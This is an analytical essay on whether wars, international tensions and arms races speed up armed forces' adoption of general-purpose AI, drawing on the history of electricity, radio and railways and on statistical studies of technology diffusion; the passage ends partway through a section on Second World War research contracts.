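# How emergencies, international tensions and arms races speed up military adoption of general-purpose AI

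## What does it mean for armed forces to adopt general-purpose AI, and how fast does it usually go?

Military adoption of general-purpose AI is the process by which armed forces begin to regularly use artificial intelligence that can do many different tasks. The best-known such systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can summarise intelligence reports, draft orders, translate messages or write software without being designed separately for each job. Civilian companies build most of them and sell them to both ministries and ordinary offices. Armed forces have usually needed decades to adopt earlier broadly useful inventions, such as electricity and the computer. War, crisis or rivalry may shorten that time. To judge whether they do, we first need to know what adoption involves and how fast it goes without such pressures.

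### The terms

Economists call inventions general-purpose technologies only if they keep improving for a long time, have many uses in many industries, and need complementary inventions to deliver their full benefit. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest attempt to apply the idea to armed forces, explains that the screw fails the second test because nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things. A computer passes because it can store records, calculate statistics and entertain people. The paper's example of complementary invention is the electric factory. Owners saved little energy when they only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, after they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the plant.

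General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many different tasks, chiefly large language models and the systems built on them. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. AI made for one task, such as a program that picks out vehicles in drone video, is not included. "General-purpose AI" describes what a model can do now, while calling AI a "general-purpose technology" is partly a forecast that its effects will resemble those of electricity. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of such technologies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone can identify such a technology in advance, in a roundtable on Ding's book about national economies (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*).

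An armed force adopts a technology when it starts using it regularly. Buying the technology or having access to it is not enough. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across units, services and countries.

Three pressures might speed up adoption. An emergency is a sudden danger, such as the outbreak of war, that makes delay immediately harmful. International tension is a raised expectation of conflict between states that are not yet fighting each other. An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military strength unusually fast, each in response to the other. Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond.

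### Six measures of adoption

Claims about how fast an army is adopting AI are often based on whatever number was easiest to collect. It helps to rank the possible measures from easiest to hardest to satisfy.

| Measure | What one counts | How it can rise without the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People with an account or a licence | Headquarters can open accounts for a whole service at once, whether or not anyone wants them |
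| Active users | People who use the tool in a given week or month | Many may try it briefly, or ask it one short question a week |
| Tokens | Pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes | One automated process can run through more text than thousands of people, on work that nobody needed |
| Tasks changed | Jobs that people now do differently | Staff may draft faster while the plans, units and chain of command stay as they were |
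| Doctrine and organisation changed | Manuals, posts, units and promotion paths that the force has rebuilt around the tool | The new methods may fail against a real enemy |
| Military effect | Battles, losses, speed or cost, against what would have happened otherwise | |

An increase at one stage of adoption does not prove an increase at the next, because each stage has its own requirement. People first need a reason to log in, then work worth automating, then a commander willing to reorganise. Armed forces with access to the same technology have often got different results from it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, yet the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and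 concentrate its forces quickly. In 1940 the British, French and Germans all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together.

Forces do not always climb the ladder in order, either. A handful of specialists can produce a large military effect with a tool that most of the force never touches. British codebreakers did this in the First World War when they read German diplomatic traffic and helped expose the Zimmermann telegram. The number of users is therefore weak evidence of how large an effect a tool is having.

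The top rung is also the hardest to measure. An economist can compare a factory's output before and after it bought motors, but an army at peace has no comparable output, and an army at war changes many things at once. On the lower rungs, a jump in token use after a war breaks out may owe more to a better or cheaper model released that month than to the war. Defence ministries and their suppliers also have reasons to report flattering figures. Victor Seow, a historian who contributed to the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, asks what counts as successful uptake "and according to whose metrics". He observes that technical systems that look coherent from afar are often patchy up close and prone to overstatement.

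### The ordinary American route

In the United States a new military tool ordinarily passes through seven steps, which overlap in practice.

1. **Requirement.** A service identifies something it cannot do, writes down what a new system must achieve, and gets senior officials to approve the document.
2. **Budget.** The Department of Defense asks for the money in its yearly request, and Congress has to vote it.
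3. **Contract.** Officials invite bids, choose a supplier and settle terms. A losing bidder can lodge a formal protest.
4. **Security authorisation.** Before software runs on a military network, an official must examine how it might leak or corrupt data and accept the remaining risk. Clearance for an office network does not carry over to a secret one.
5. **Testing.** Testers check whether the system meets its specification and whether ordinary troops can work with it in realistic conditions. For AI this is a large part of assurance, the testing, evaluation and review meant to show that a system is reliable, controllable and lawful to use.
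6. **Training.** Units learn to operate the system, and somebody has to write the courses and release people to attend them.
7. **Doctrine.** The service revises its written guidance on how to fight, and sometimes its posts and units, to take account of the new tool.

Official figures cover the duration of this path as a whole and do not separate, for example, budget delays from testing delays. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in its 2026 assessment of major weapon programmes that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. The quicker "middle tier" pathway, for rapid prototyping and fielding, is meant to take 5 years, but GAO found that some programmes had entered it with technologies that needed longer to develop.

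Adoption is slow partly because the department must secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, according to Legis1's summary of another GAO report. The summary describes an incentive to award large contracts and commit funds quickly, before somebody moves the money to another programme, and a habit of measuring success by money spent. The report, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), gives the Army's augmented-reality headgear for close combat as an example. The Army has made three attempts at it since 2018, and GAO lists it among the programmes that have yet to deliver.

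The 12-year figure applies only partly to AI, because it comes from the most expensive weapon programmes. A language model that a company already sells needs no prototype or production line, and the supplier has done most of the development before the first meeting. Buying software should therefore take much less time than buying a warship, even if nobody hurries or waives a rule. The figure also covers only the time until a first capability is delivered, which on the ladder is close to mere access. Most of the training and nearly all of the rewriting of doctrine come after that. Much of the talk of AI arriving in an armed force "in months" compares the first rung for software with the first rung for hardware, so it is little help in estimating how long the higher rungs take.

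### Broad, late and partly through industry

Ding and Dafoe offer the best-developed theory of those upper rungs. They note that scholars of military innovation have mostly studied weapons and weapon platforms, such as nuclear arms and aircraft carriers, which have a limited set of uses. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces in a different way.

General-purpose AI has broad effects on armed forces because many modest applications add up, including routine ones such as keeping a unit's accounts. The change doesn't depend on a single war-winning device. This breadth makes the effects hard to forecast, as it did with earlier technologies. People first used the steam engine only to pump water out of mines, and a US Department of Commerce survey in the late 1940s estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the whole country's needs.

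The effects also take time to appear, because they depend on complementary inventions, reorganisation and new skills. Industries close to the invention face this delay too. Ding and Dafoe mention that the hearing aid and computer industries adopted semiconductors within a decade, while the telephone industry took much longer, even though Bell Labs had developed them largely for that industry.

Part of the effect comes through industry. A country whose factories become more productive can make more and better weapons, even if its generals ignore the technology. Such a technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so the civilian economy sets the pace, and an armed force can exploit the technology fully only if it can draw on a strong civilian base of engineers, companies and infrastructure.

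Ding and Dafoe use electricity as their evidence. The 2021 version of *Engines of power* takes as its starting points the electric dynamo of 1871, a machine that turns motion into current, and the steam turbine generator of 1884, which helped make central power stations possible. The version published in a journal in 2023 dates the dynamo to 1866 and replaces the generator with the transformer of 1886, which shows how imprecise any such starting point is.

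Contemporaries expected electric weapons. Magazines of the period promised rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought an electrical machine able to kill whole armies would bring peace. What armed forces got was searchlights, telephones, electrically fired guns, radio and, in the 1940s, radar. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe trace two of the applications through their stages:

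| Application | First military capability | First use in war | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, navies | 1900 (British fleet) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Royal Navy, a patchy global network) |
| Radio, air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffective | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of guns, navies | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electric firing of guns, armies | 1950s (US miniguns) | 1960s (Vietnam) | 1960s (10,000 bought) |

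Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The leading navy took another 26 years to build a working radio network, and the German air force took 50. The last row is the weakest example, because a motor-driven machine gun of the 1950s is a different device from a battleship's firing circuit and could as easily be called a new invention as a late adoption.

The US armed forces were slow to adopt electrical technology for reasons that are still familiar. One was staffing. Fiske proposed a corps of naval and military electricians in 1890, but nobody formed one until the war with Spain eight years later. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Technical standards also caused delay. Until 1898 the army's coastal forts ran on direct current although civilian industry was moving to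 alternating current, and the expense of keeping separate systems eventually pushed the army to follow. Officers' resistance was a third obstacle. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but captains used to being masters of their ships disliked a device that let superiors on land give them orders, and full integration took about fifteen years. One scholar whom Ding and Dafoe quote concludes that it took the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to force the change. An emergency may therefore help overcome resistance rooted in rank and habit, though in this case it came long after the equipment was available.

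The industrial effect was larger and less visible. Electric motors supplied slightly under 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Factories that ran on them could mass-produce standardised goods. Britain entered the First World War with 154 aeroplanes and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Electricity was only one cause of that increase, and the case does not show how much it contributed.

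### Russia, Britain and the submarine

To show that the civilian base matters, Ding and Dafoe compare the British and Russian forces before and during the First World War. Russia's military was ambitious. It sponsored research, trained scientists, subsidised domestic firms and tested materials. It also had successes. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School in 1877, and the Russians pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904.

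None of this gave Russia an electrified military. Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. When war stopped the imports, its factories could not make replacements. Russia's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Germans read that army's marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe cite two writers on military signals who blame the defeat largely on an almost total lack of signal communication.

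Russia's success with submarines suggests that its failure with electricity was not due to being poorer than Britain or to any reluctance in its armed forces to adopt new technology. Either problem should have held back submarines too. They appeared in the same years as electricity and changed naval warfare, but they had few civilian uses and needed only a narrow pool of skilled people. The Russian navy had 18 diesel-electric boats before the First World War, the best of them equal to foreign designs, and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in all, and Russian boats of the Bars class sank eight in 1916–17.

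The comparison is clever but imperfect. The army suffered the disaster at Tannenberg, whereas the navy ran the submarines, so the two outcomes may reflect differences between the two organisations. The theory does get some support from the earlier war with Japan, when the Russian navy also depended on German wireless equipment and suffered for it. Submarines were also partly electrical, and Russia's reliance on Germany for their diesel-electric engines was among the main weaknesses of its boats. This fits the theory but makes the contrast between the two cases less clear. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge a further limit, which is that the evidence covers only one technology in one period.

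The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. The Royal Navy fitted radio to its fleet in 1900 and had a patchy network by 1914. Radio, a single application of electricity, therefore spread through the service best placed to use it at about the same pace as the submarine. (The comparison somewhat favors radio, because it covers only the leading navy.) Much of the long delay in the military's wider adoption of electricity came from the succession of applications, from searchlights in the 1870s to radar about seventy years later, each of which required new inventions and new supporters. An armed force might therefore adopt one AI tool quickly and still be decades from a general transformation. Anyone who claims that a war has sped up "AI adoption" should say whether they mean a single tool or the general transformation.

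### The case for fast spread

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly. In earlier work that Ding and Dafoe dispute, Drezner argues that these technologies have a greater levelling effect than prestige projects such as space programmes. Private firms dominate general-purpose technologies and fixed costs are low, he reasons, so countries that lag behind can buy or copy what the leaders invented.

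Horowitz explains why commercial technologies spread quickly. A company that develops a technology for profit wants to sell it widely, and its competitors abroad want to imitate it. Railways had great military value in the nineteenth century, but merchants who wanted to ship goods quickly drove the construction of dense networks around the world, and no army could keep a lasting lead in them. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no commercial market, are expensive and highly secret, and have very few imitators. Horowitz adds that training a complex AI model takes a great deal of computing power, but running the finished model takes far less, and software is easy to copy. Firms and researchers who publish their code and findings make AI spread even faster.

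He qualifies this with a second scenario, in which early adopters would keep their lead for longer. Some of the most valuable military uses may have no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even where an equivalent exists, as with image recognition, a military version needs extra protection against hacking and deception. And if most countries remain unable to afford the computing, AI will spread slowly, through deals between governments or through espionage.

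In Horowitz's account, an armed force needs both the technology and adoption capacity, meaning the money, skills and organisational flexibility to put an innovation to use. The financial demands depend on what each unit costs and whether a commercial market helps pay for it. He also asks whether the innovation disrupts what the force sees as its central task, and whether it threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

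Horowitz's standard example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had invested less in battleships. They came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield with striking power of its own, and overtook the Royal Navy. Later adopters understood the idea but struggled to put it into practice. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and China was just starting to become competent after twenty years of work when Horowitz was writing in 2018.

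By the same reasoning, some AI tools should enter a force much more easily than others. Project Maven, a US programme to analyse drone video with commercial image-recognition methods, did not disrupt anyone's career. (The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted planning, intelligence and targeting software, built by Palantir, is named after it.) Swarms of cheap drones under a single operator would disrupt an air force built around highly trained pilots in expensive aircraft. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects most military AI to work far from the battlefield, in logistics and personnel. Those offices can also adopt AI tools with the least resistance.

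### What each account predicts for AI

The disagreement is partly about what "diffusion" means. Ding and Dafoe use the word for the spread of a technology inside one country's economy or military, and in their view an army that acquires a single dynamo has not adopted electricity. Drezner and Horowitz are concerned with how soon other countries can get the technology at all. The early stages of adoption can spread quickly between countries while the later stages proceed slowly within them, and Horowitz's insistence on organisational change suggests that he would expect something like this.

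Ding and Dafoe expect AI to affect militaries mainly through communications, decision support, intelligence, logistics and more efficient weapons factories. They think autonomous weapons will matter less than the attention they receive suggests. They base their rough estimate of timing on electricity, which needed about four decades. The current wave of AI began with advances in deep learning in the early 2010s, so its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. They criticise forecasts of ten to twenty years for confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption of it. They expect militaries with links to a wide base of AI engineers to benefit more than those with a few star researchers, and they think existing balances of power may become more entrenched.

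Horowitz expects applications that draw on commercial AI to reach many armed forces relatively quickly, giving the first user only a brief lead. He expects specialised military systems to spread more slowly and matter more for the balance of power. The advantage goes to armed forces that reorganise, so the leading power is at the greatest risk of falling behind because it has the most invested in its current organisation.

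The two accounts therefore differ most clearly on the United States. On Ding and Dafoe's reasoning, its very strong civilian AI industry should put its military ahead of rivals whose civilian industries are weaker or less closely linked to their armed forces. On Horowitz's, it could repeat the Royal Navy's mistake because it has the most successful existing military organisation. The evidence would favour Horowitz if American forces gained broad access to AI early but barely changed their doctrine and units, while a rival less tied to its existing organisation rebuilt its own. It would favour Ding and Dafoe if rivals bought or copied similar models but still could not get them to work across their forces because they lacked engineers.

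Both timetables are rough. The one ending in the 2050s takes its length from a single case, and Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that the wait for economic gains has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. Horowitz's 2018 article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one limited task, and assumes that each new use needs a new algorithm. General-purpose models weaken that assumption. They may also weaken one of Ding and Dafoe's, because a model that writes software can do some of the work of fitting itself into an organisation, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory or train an electrician. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion for this sort of reason. If it does, a lack of skills and supporting technology would delay adoption less than it did in 1900, but resistance within the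 forces, like that of captains who disliked taking orders by radio, would remain.

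## Why would danger make a government adopt a technology sooner?

Most new technologies meet resistance from people protecting something they already have, as the naval captains who disliked taking orders by radio did. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*, start from this resistance in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They note that most countries get most of their new technology from abroad, so the pace of adoption depends less on invention than on whether a government lets the technology in and helps it along. Adoption costs money and hurts people whose property or skills are tied to the old equipment. Those people lobby, and a government that listens can grant them a monopoly, restrict imports or set a safety standard that the newcomer can't meet. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the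 economists Comin and Hobijn that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

When an armed force adopts a new technology, the losers may be pilots, the firm that holds a maintenance contract, or a legislator whose district builds the old vehicle. A minister can overrule all of them, but loses votes, favours and the goodwill of officers by doing so, and has little reason to accept those losses when the country faces no pressing threat. *Technological change and international relations* (Drezner, 2019) also treats technological change as a redistribution that creates winners and losers, and argues that world politics affects how fast that change happens.

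### Creative insecurity

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, built a theory on this conflict. In an excerpt Georgia Tech published from a feature about his book, he explains that progress creates winners and losers, and "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". He argues that leaders override the losers when they fear foreign states more than they fear rivals at home. He calls this condition creative insecurity and defines it as the military and economic threat from abroad minus the danger from political and economic rivalries inside the country. A government with both hostile neighbours and a civil conflict may therefore have very little creative insecurity.

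Taylor's (2018) lecture slides, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, give two reasons why a threatened government would want new technology. It may need to build its own weapons. It may also depend on imports that an enemy could cut off, in which case new industries can earn the foreign currency to pay for them or make substitutes at home. Taylor argues that domestic tensions between classes, regions and ethnic groups work against innovation, because it shifts wealth and power among these groups.

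Taylor grades countries from 1, where domestic tensions clearly dominate, to 5, where foreign threats do. A country scores higher if it has few strikes, low inequality, heavy dependence on imported food and energy, a long recent history of foreign conflict and no recent civil war. He compares these grades with innovation rates from 1970 to 2010. He also reports that, from 1975 to 1995, innovation correlated more strongly with the higher levels of military confrontation, on a scale from no action through threats and displays of force to war. He classes Finland, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea as rapid innovators, and all of them had neighbours they could reasonably fear.

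I would not lean heavily on the grades.

Few strikes and low inequality may help innovation regardless of any foreign threat. Threatened countries also tend to have powerful allies, and Taylor himself lists overseas training and foreign technical assistance among the ways engineers pick up unwritten knowledge. An unsigned blog review of his book, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), praises the theory but objects that the level of threat is a qualitative judgement on which historians may disagree. The reviewer adds that the danger has to be serious and fairly long-lasting, since an imminent attack would take every available resource for immediate defence. If that is right, years of tension should help a new technology more than a sudden emergency would.

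### When waiting stops paying

A government can adopt a technology now or wait a year. The benefit of waiting, C, includes postponing the expense, possibly getting a better version, and avoiding a fight with domestic opponents for now. If L is the loss from lacking the technology in a war and p is the chance of war that year, adopting now is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

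In an invented example, waiting a year saves a government 20 units of money, and fighting a war without the tool costs it 500. The threshold is 20 ÷ 500, or 4 per cent. If the government puts the yearly chance of war at 3 per cent, it expects to lose 15 by waiting and to save 20, so it waits. The other rows of the table, also invented, change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Saving from waiting | Loss that the tool would prevent | Threshold | Chance of war | Decision |
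|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 500 | 4% | 3% | Wait |
| Tension rises | 20 | 500 | 4% | 6% | Adopt |
| A rival fields a better version | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 3% | Adopt |
| The tool becomes cheaper | 10 | 500 | 2% | 3% | Adopt |
| Domestic opponents organise | 50 | 500 | 10% | 3% | Wait |
| Troops have only an even chance of mastering it in time | 20 | 250 | 8% | 3% | Wait |

Tension raises the chance of war above the threshold at which a government adopts the technology, without changing that threshold. A rival's advance or a cheaper tool lowers the threshold. In all three cases, an outside observer sees only that a government that was waiting has started to buy. If a crisis and a price cut arrive in the same year, the observer can't tell from the purchase alone which of them mattered.

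A government has good reason to delay buying a tool whose price is still falling, because the same money will buy more next year. It has little reason to wait if the tool is already cheap. Rapid progress in AI could therefore delay a purchase that locks a military into one model for years, while hardly affecting a subscription that it can switch at any time.

Once war has broken out, the chance of war is 100 per cent and the example gives 500 against 20, so further danger can hardly strengthen the case for adoption. The decision then depends on the last row, which covers whether troops can learn to use the tool before the fighting ends and whether the money would do more good spent on ammunition.

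The calculation also assumes that leaders see the tool as an answer to the danger. Brummer (2020), in *Innovation and Threats*, cites a comparison by Schmid and Huang, who attribute Japan's adoption of railways and China's failure to adopt them to different beliefs about how railways affected national security. Leaders who see the need for a technology may still lack the means to adopt it. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, observes that vulnerable states have an incentive to copy the leading powers or counter them with innovations, yet often copy late or unevenly. He attributes this variation partly to how well a state can extract resources from its society.

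### Ministers or officers

So far this section has treated adoption as a single decision by the government. In practice, a minister can sign a contract in a week, and then officers have to change how they work. Political scientists disagree about whether ministers or officers bring about real change in an armed force.

Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* that officers left to themselves rarely innovate, but that a rising threat leads civilian leaders to examine their armed forces closely and force them to change. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* therefore classes his theory as top-down. Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, and drew on organisation theory, which explains why large institutions keep to their routines, and balance-of-power theory, which explains how states respond to stronger rivals.

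Routine particularly appeals to soldiers. The Niskanen Center summarises a later essay in which Posen argues that armed forces adopt doctrine to reduce uncertainty, which arises partly because they can seldom practise realistically. An army may not discover that new software is bad until a war, whereas a bank would find out within days, so an officer may have good reason to distrust an untried method.

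Posen's mechanism works only if civilian leaders can agree on what to demand. *Civilian Control of the Military* gives some reason to think danger helps them agree. It predicts that civilian leaders will be more divided, and their control over the military weaker, when the external threat is low. By that reasoning, danger gives ministers a motive to make demands and also makes it harder for the military to play them off against one another.

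Rosen (1994) argues in *Winning the Next War* that armed forces are not doomed to prepare for the last war. In peacetime, Rosen argues, innovation comes from respected senior officers who notice that the security environment has changed. They work out a new theory of how to win, turn it into tasks that units can practise, and create a path to promotion for younger officers who specialise in those tasks. The promotion path keeps the new method in use after its sponsor retires, but it is slow, because a captain who takes up a new speciality needs many years to become a general.

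Rosen treats wartime innovation as a separate problem with its own bottlenecks. War gives a military organisation a motive to change, but leaves it short of the time and information it needs to change well. A commander has weeks to change a method that took years to build, and often can't tell whether it failed because the idea was wrong, the troops were tired or the enemy had adapted.

Danger matters in both accounts, since Rosen's officers are also responding to the outside world. The accounts differ on who acts on the danger and how soon. The history of radio in the US Navy fits Posen better, because pressure from outside the service overcame the captains' resistance. Naval officers worked out much of how to use the American aircraft carrier between the wars, which fits Rosen better.

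A frightened minister can quickly widen access to general-purpose AI by ordering accounts for every headquarters, but it takes much longer to produce a generation of officers who have built careers on the new tools. Even if Posen is right about who starts the process, how far adoption goes may depend on the slower career changes Rosen describes.

### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad have carried out the broadest statistical test of whether a dangerous world speeds up adoption. They ask why many technologies spread faster in many countries at once during some periods, not why one country or technology is faster than another.

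Their formal model adds lobbies to a calculation like the one in the invented example. A government chooses how much to support a new technology. Firms that would lose from the technology reward the government for blocking it, and consumers reward the government for letting it in. The country may then have a dispute with a foreign state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If they are close in strength, both escalate, and the technology improves the country's chance of winning.

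When power is spread evenly among states, close contests are more likely, and a small gain in strength more often changes the result. In the model, the government therefore gains more from supporting the technology, and the firms have less reason to oppose it because they too would suffer if the country lost.

To test this, Milner and Solstad added about 16,000 observations from 1990 onwards to Comin and Hobijn's database of technology use. The expanded database covers nearly 160 countries (the paper's conclusion says almost 170) from 1820 to 2008, and 20 technologies, including railways, electricity, tractors, steelmaking, computers and mobile phones. For each country and technology, they measured the yearly growth in units per person. They dropped a technology once its use began to decline in the country that used it most, so that sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would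 not count as a failure to adopt.

Their main explanatory variable is system concentration, a measure of how unevenly states share power. They first calculate each state's average share of the world total in six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. With n states, and s standing for each state's share, the formula is:

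$$\text{concentration} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum s^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}}$$

The measure is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. Over the period it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Low values mean a more competitive world, and Milner and Solstad show in their appendix that they go with more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending.

The main regression has 82,567 observations and controls for regime type, recent war, recent civil war and how far away others were already using the technology. The coefficient on concentration is −0.336, so a typical fall in concentration of 0.04 (one standard deviation) raises average annual growth in technology use by about 1.3 percentage points, from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent. Over ten years, units per person would grow by 72 per cent instead of 52 per cent.

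In their *Online Appendix*, Milner and Solstad also replace concentration with direct measures of conflict. The table converts the main estimates from the paper and the appendix into percentage points of yearly growth.

| Change | Coefficient | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration falls by 0.04 | −0.336 | +1.3 points |
| Military disputes worldwide double | 0.018 (on the logarithm) | +1.2 points |
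| The share of countries entering disputes rises by 10 points | 0.039 | +0.4 points |
| The country was itself at war the year before | 0.004 | +0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| The country had a civil war the year before | −0.007 | −0.7 points |

Adoption rises with disputes around the world. A country's own recent war has no consistent effect, and the estimate changes sign between versions of the regression. Milner and Solstad had expected something like this, because war causes destruction as well as giving governments a reason to modernise. Civil war tends to go with slower adoption, which is consistent with Taylor's theory, although the estimate is not statistically significant in every version.

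The result for a country's own wars is weak evidence about its army's use of technology. A wartime government may transfer lorries and telephones from civilians to troops, which would barely change the national count per person. The war variable also treats all interstate wars alike, whether the country was fighting for survival or sending an expedition overseas.

Milner and Solstad find that past changes in concentration help predict later adoption, beyond what past adoption already predicts, but that past adoption does not help predict later changes in concentration. When they include the previous year's adoption in a worldwide regression, the coefficient on concentration drops to −0.066, which implies that adoption rises by about 0.3 points in the first year after a typical fall in concentration. On those figures, the effect builds gradually and reaches roughly two-thirds of its full size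 after five years, which fits a tense decade better than a sudden alarm.

### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad illustrate this mechanism with Sweden. By 1853, its parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice obtained royal permission to build them with private money and had failed both times. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry.

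The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and dominated the Swedish parliamentary session that began the next month. Sweden was not fighting, but its politicians worried about how the war would affect the European order. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to large public investment in railways, and the government put a naval engineering colonel, Nils Ericson, in charge. By the early 1870s railways were taking almost 15 per cent of state revenue.

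People had known for years that trains could move troops, so a new discovery can't explain the change. The Swedish case is therefore a good example of danger overcoming resistance, but it illustrates the statistics less well. The concentration of world power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which on the main estimate would add less than half a point to yearly growth. Swedish politicians were also reacting to the outbreak of a particular war, whereas the regression measures the effect of a slow shift in world power.

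### Could something else explain the result?

Most of the 20 technologies are civilian, and none is a weapon. Armies use lorries, ships and radios, but the data record how many a whole country has. The study is therefore mainly evidence about the industrial base on which Ding and Dafoe think military strength depends, and only indirect evidence about how quickly a force reorganises. Milner and Solstad find that the relationship becomes about 20 per cent stronger when they leave out televisions and cash machines, the two technologies they consider least useful in a confrontation. But a good part of the result comes from communication technologies, since leaving them out shrinks the coefficient from −0.336 to −0.209.

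A more serious problem is that concentration has only one value a year, shared by every country, so the 82,567 observations contain fewer than 200 separate values of the main variable. Milner and Solstad allow for errors that persist within one country's use of one technology, but not for shocks that hit all countries in the same year, such as a fall in shipping costs or a worldwide recession. As a result, the main estimate probably looks more precise than it is.

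They also run the test with 188 observations, one for each year. Concentration remains strongly related to adoption, with a coefficient of −0.352. Controlling for the world's average level of democracy shrinks the coefficient to −0.225 and reduces the effect of a typical fall in concentration from 1.4 points a year to 0.9. One global trend accounts for over a third of the apparent effect, and others, such as freer trade or cheaper energy, might account for more of it. The usual remedy is to compare countries only within the same year, but that would remove concentration from the analysis.

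Despite the tension of the Cold War, adoption was about 1.8 points a year slower during it, even after allowing for concentration of power. In the five years after a world war it was 2.4 points faster, which may reflect rebuilding more than fear. Supply could also explain why adoption is faster when many powers compete. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that a few dominant powers can more easily agree to withhold technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology, while many competing powers will sell to each other's enemies. Countries may then adopt faster because they can get the technology, even if they want it no more than before. Milner and Solstad think demand matters more, since governments took few steps to limit transfers of most of these technologies.

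Brummer avoids the problem of a single yearly value by measuring danger separately for each country, using the strength of states whose foreign policies differ from its own. He finds that countries facing greater threats innovate more, in general and at the frontier of defence technology. But he measures innovation, which he stresses is separate from diffusion. A threatened country may invent a great deal while its army is slow to use any of it, and a country can buy a finished AI model from abroad without inventing anything.

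## Did past wars and crises speed up general-purpose technologies?

Emergencies have sped up some broadly useful technologies, but mostly ones that had already been invented, and the armed force that paid for the work has not always gained the most from it. Unlike the national averages used by Milner and Solstad and by Brummer, histories of individual programmes can show how this happens, because they record when the alarm came, how much money followed, how developed the technology already was and what remained afterwards. Most of the well-documented programmes are American, and people write more histories of successes than of failures.

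### Research contracts in the Second World War

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June of that year Vannevar Bush, an engineer and former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to fund weapons research. A year later the committee became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed contracts with universities and companies. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in recent prices. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

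The office first required that any project help win the current war. It therefore put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which its leaders regarded as weapons for a later war. Some projects, such as microwave radar, took up problems on which progress had stalled. One branch of the office advised on producing the new devices and another helped get them onto the battlefield, so the office covered more of the path from idea to use than a research agency usually does.

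Gross and Sampat study what happened after the war. They divide the country into clusters, each of which is one field of technology in one county, and calculate the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded. They then estimate this equation for 1930 to 1970:

$$\ln(\text{patents}_{ict}) = \sum_{t}\beta_t\,\ln(\text{funded share}_{ic})\times \text{Year}_t + \alpha_{ic} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

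The subscripts stand for county, field and year. The term α removes permanent differences between clusters, δ removes whatever affected all clusters in a given year, and ε is the error. Each β measures how strongly patenting in that year was associated with the wartime share, compared with 1930. β did not climb before the war, as it would have if the office had simply backed places where patenting was already rising.

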